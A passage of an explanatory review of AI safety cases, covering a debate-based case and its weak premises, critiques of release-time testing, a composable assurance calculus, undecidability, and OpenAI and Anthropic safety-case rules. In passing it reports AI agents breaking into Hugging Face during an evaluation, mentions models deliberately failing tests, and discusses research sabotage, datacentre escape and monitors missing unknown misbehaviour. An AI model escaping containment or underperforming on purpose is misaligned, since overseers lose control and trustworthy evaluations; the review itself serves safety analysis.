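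Line 2 has several weak points. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but shared biases will not. Researchers can test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. The premise about slight alterations to M has an empty evidence box. In their preferred protocol, questions that violate this premise get no answer, which is safe but makes the system less useful.

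Debaters might also win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find with a realistic amount of computing. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that their protocol would solve this. Debaters could also define a term one way in one subclaim and differently elsewhere, which a judge who sees only the last subclaim will not notice. Some debate protocols use cross-examination to catch this, but the prover-estimator version does not.

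Line 4 is false by definition for high-stakes uses, where a few bad actions can do great damage. Line 3 is false too, because retraining after a mistake comes too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by checking candidate actions before the system takes them, but are far from confident that this will work.

The sketch also treats every claim as either true or false. According to the paper, probabilities would be preferable in a real case. Using them would raise the problem Barrett and colleagues found, that when a case has many premises, each has to be almost certain.

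### Hazards and the whole life of the system

Feakins and colleagues think that cases like this one depart from the engineering tradition they borrow from. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. It records how they identified hazards, assessed and controlled the risks, and decided what level of risk was acceptable. Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases instead justify a finished model at release, on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the argument for their safety.

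They also complain that one published case about cyberattacks gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Formalising would expose this gap, because a derivation needs an axiom that leads from the test results to the claim. It would help less with their main complaint, because if nobody examined the choice of training data, no axiom would mention it and the derivation would still be valid.

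The debate case is less vulnerable than most, since it rests on how developers train the agent and continues into deployment. But it starts from a model already trained on a large body of text. Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the developers did at that earlier stage, for example to keep the model from learning about chemical and biological weapons. The case also divides harm into research sabotage, malicious code and escape from the datacentre, but develops the argument only for sabotage.

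*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains why AI makes purely deductive cases harder to write. Engineers of traditional systems work from a specification and can trace a failure to a component, whereas developers of large models discover many of the models' abilities only after training. The paper sorts safety arguments into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative ones. It links these categories to deductive, inductive, statistical, analogical and abductive reasoning. Abductive reasoning infers the best explanation for the evidence. For example, if a model keeps failing a hacking test, the best explanation may be that it cannot hack, unless there is reason to think it is failing on purpose.

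Comparative arguments are common because many AI tasks have no agreed right answers to test against. They are easy to write as deductions: if the new system's risk is no higher than the old one's, and the old one's risk is acceptable, then the new one's is too. But according to the review, the old system, which may be a group of people, often never had formal certification. The premise that its risk is acceptable is then unsupported.

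The review also notes that many applications run on a language model that belongs to another company, which may update it without notice. An axiom about version 3 doesn't cover version 4, and a hospital that uses the model may not know that the version has changed.

### Rules for a changing model

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI-26) proposes a calculus that updates safety claims automatically as developers change and combine models. Each claim is a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. In one example, an image classifier has a robustness of 0.85, measured as its accuracy under a standard attack. The evidence field contains a digital fingerprint of the model, so reusing the record for an altered model produces a mismatch.

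Three kinds of rule operate on these records.

- **Propagation** turns a claim about one item into a claim about what developers make from it. A dataset might contain no personal information according to a yes-or-no check. A model trained on it gets a different claim, a score between 0 and 1 for how well it resists attempts to extract memorised data. That score comes from new tests.
- **Aggregation** combines claims about several components. If two models with robustness 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a cautious rule might give the pair the lower score, 0.6.
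- **Dependency** makes one claim rely on others. A question-answering system counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search component finds enough of the relevant documents.

The aggregation rule is unsound for majority voting that counts disagreement between two models as a failure, unless there is a further premise about how the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 attacked images right and the other gets 60 right. If their mistakes fall on different images, both are right on only 40. They disagree on the other 60, so there is no majority on those images and the pair scores 0.4.

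The dependency rule has a different problem. Zhao writes it as "if the truthfulness claim is valid, then the data and search claims are verified", which makes the two checks necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient. Yet the sample program approves the truthfulness claim after verifying the evidence beneath it, which requires the reverse implication. Inferring that implication from Zhao's rule would be affirming the consequent, and it is doubtful as an axiom because a system can find the right document and then misquote it.

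Zhao built a prototype and tried it on a system that looks up documents before it answers. The prototype automatically blocked deployments that violated a preset safety policy. This is useful for weekly or daily releases, when nobody has time to rewrite a long document. But this shows only that the prototype enforces its policy, and people still have to judge whether the policy's thresholds and rules make a system safe.

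### Does undecidability make this hopeless?

Some researchers conclude from the theory of computation that nobody can verify alignment at all. Gumbau Mezquita, for example, recently claimed that no algorithm can verify the safety of AGI in general.

1. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P and launches a cyberattack if P ever stops.
2. The agent is dangerous exactly when P stops.
3. A checker that was right about every agent could therefore tell us whether any program stops.
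4. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem generalises the result. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

These theorems assume that the checker must handle every possible program, always finish and always give a definite answer, and that the programs have unlimited time and memory. A developer can relax all of these conditions. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier could refuse to certify a system that it cannot prove safe, even if the system is safe.

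Even if no procedure can decide the safety of every system, a particular system may still have a safety proof. Undecidability only arises for infinitely many cases. For any single agent, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "dangerous" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

The two claims are connected. Suppose a sound, checkable calculus K could prove the safety of every safe agent of the kind above. Two programs running side by side, as in the proof about equations, would then form the impossible checker. So for any sound, checkable K, there is a safe agent whose safety K cannot prove. That agent need not be one anybody wants to build, and a stronger calculus may prove it safe.

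Developers can also choose designs that are easy to prove things about. Suppose an AI model is meant to affect the world only through a small program that passes on one of ten approved messages and discards everything else. Engineers can prove that the program will never pass on any other message, whatever the model computes, even if no algorithm could predict which message the model will send. The proof covers only the small program, so somebody still has to establish that the ten messages are harmless and that the model has no other way to affect the world.

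The debate case is weak because several of its premises lack evidence, not because of undecidability. Its datacentre is a finite system, with fixed memory and a limited running time, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine what the software inside can do.

### What developers require

In September 2026 OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases about training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

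*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the guidelines. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

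The dissenting report resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. Some of the other rules would be easy to formalise. For example, the run has to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit. This is a first-order claim about every alert, and engineers could prove that the training control software obeys it. They could not prove in the same way that the monitor raises an alert whenever a model misbehaves. OpenAI asks for monitors that catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. Engineers would have to test whether a monitor does this, and the requirement doesn't cover unknown kinds.

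The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about relying on lists of risks in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, a part of the life cycle that concerns Feakins and colleagues.

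By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced a safety case process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and OpenAI concluded from this that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. The incident is a reason to doubt the debate case's assumption of a secure datacentre, although the datacentre in that sketch would be fully offline.

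None of these accounts mentions a requirement for a formal derivation. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. An explanation in English would meet that requirement. The debate case, most of whose authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, is also in English, with a CAE diagram. Other developers or institutes may ask for formal derivations, but if so, they have not done so prominently.

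OpenAI has since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor how the models work. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A rule such as "if perplexity falls below this number, show these safeguards" would be easy to write as an axiom. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.
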